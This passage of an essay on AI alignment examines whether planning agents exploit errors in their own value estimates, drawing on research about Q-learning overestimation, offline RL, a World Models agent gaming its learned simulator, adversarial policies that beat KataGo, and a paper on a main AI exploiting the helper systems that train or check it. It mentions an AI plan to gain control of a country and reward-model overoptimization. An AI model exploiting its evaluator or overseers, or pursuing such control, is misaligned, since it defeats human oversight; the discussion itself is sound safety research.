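Suppose there are ten such actions, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average 0, but the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average. The agent therefore expects a reward of 1.54 from a situation that is worth nothing. If γ is 0.99, it passes 1.52 of this back to the action that led there, and so overestimates that action too.

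This agent tends to pick options it has overestimated, simply because it chooses the highest estimate. It needs no desire to be fooled and no ability to think about its own values, so the planner theory is more plausible for agents that don't reflect.

But if the agent can act, it corrects its overestimates by pursuing them. It tries the action that it values at 1.54, receives no reward, and lowers the estimate. The runner-up now looks best, at about 1.00 on average, so the agent tries that and lowers its estimate too. It continues until no action looks much better than 0.

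The correction is slower in large networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, by Hado van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver (2015), found that a well-known agent for Atari video games greatly overestimated its future reward in some games, even though it was constantly playing them. The researchers had the current network choose the next action and an older copy estimate that action's value, since an error in one is less likely to appear in the other. Across 49 games, the median score rose from about 94% to about 115% of a human tester's.

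An agent that learns from fixed data can't correct itself in this way. It might learn to drive from recordings of human drivers, none of whom swerved across a motorway at full speed. If it overrates swerving, nothing in the recordings contradicts the estimate, and the formula passes the error on to every action that leads up to a swerve.

Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup demonstrated the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). They trained two agents of the same design on the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse, because it could overrate an action that the first agent never took and couldn't correct the mistake by trying that action itself.

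*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Aviral Kumar and colleagues (2020), deals with this by training the agent to give lower value estimates to actions that aren't in the data. This is a mechanical version of the caution that Turner expects from a reflective agent, but the designers had to build it in.

A more capable AI could face both situations. It can try a new way of organizing a warehouse and drop it if it fails. A plan that would give the AI control of a country is closer to the case of fixed data, because the AI has no record of similar attempts and would learn that it had overrated the plan only after the damage was done.

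### An agent that exploited its own model of a game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), built an agent that found errors in its own predictions. The agent played a video game in which it had to dodge monsters' fireballs. It scored a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100, and the game counted as solved at an average score of 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a network to predict what would happen next. They then trained an agent entirely inside this network's predictions and tested it in the real game. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing, and sometimes made fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements had no such effect in the real game.

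The researchers could make the predictions more or less random. These were the average numbers of steps that the agent survived:

| Randomness setting | In the predicted game | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random in the real game scored 210 on average. The agent trained at the lowest randomness setting therefore did no better than chance in the real game, despite playing almost perfectly in its dream. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, because a trick that worked once might not work again, but too much made the predicted game too hard to learn from.

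Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that the agent could see the internal state of the network that made the predictions, which made the network easier to manipulate. A capable AI would have similar access when planning, since its planning and the predictions it relied on would be part of one system.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence about a reflective AI. An evolutionary algorithm found the trick by trying many versions of the agent, none of which could consider whether a vanishing fireball was plausible. The error was also in prediction, since the agent's score still counted survival, and the trick would have failed as soon as the agent tried it in the real game. As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed letting the agent play the real game, adding the new recordings to the training data, and repeating the process.

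### Superhuman Go programs

A far more capable system to test is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself. It chooses a move by looking ahead through many continuations and rating the resulting positions with a neural network, so it has the kind of planner that is supposed to find flaws in its own ratings.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong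 amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. Looking further ahead made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacking program still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Defences have helped only against attacks their designers already knew about. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three of them in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against a version of KataGo that had trained on positions containing the trick, 81% against one that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one that used a different type of network. They won mostly with variations on the same ring.

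This result is discouraging for adversarial training because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so nobody has to decide what counts as a correct label. Yet it fits Turner's argument better than it fits the planner theory. KataGo plays superbly against ordinary opponents, although its ratings of positions contain a serious flaw and it searches for highly rated positions on every move. Its own search did not lead it into the flaw often enough to matter, and an opponent had to be trained specifically to exploit it.

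KataGo played millions of games against itself, and whenever its own choices led to a position that it had overrated, it lost and learned from the loss. The surviving flaws were in positions that neither side tended to reach. Self-play worked like the repeated trials of the ten worthless actions. An AI in the wider world, making plans in circumstances it had never met, would not have had this correction, so its own search might well be the first thing to find the flaws.

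The Go results also don't involve a system that tries to exploit its own evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR AI, a research organization that took part in the Go work, considers cases in which one might. It distinguishes the main AI, which people will eventually use, from helper systems that train or check it. It rates several popular approaches to alignment on whether the main AI would be able to exploit the helper and would have an incentive to do so. It finds some risk in all of them and a high risk in many. It treats an AI that has good aims but can be fooled by outsiders as a lesser concern.

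KataGo belongs to the less worrying group because its goal is to win, and it sometimes fails to find the moves that would do so. A language model trained against a reward model is closer to Turner's first son, since training rewards it for outputs that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization shows that such training finds the reward model's errors, but not that the trained model keeps searching for them once the reward model is removed.
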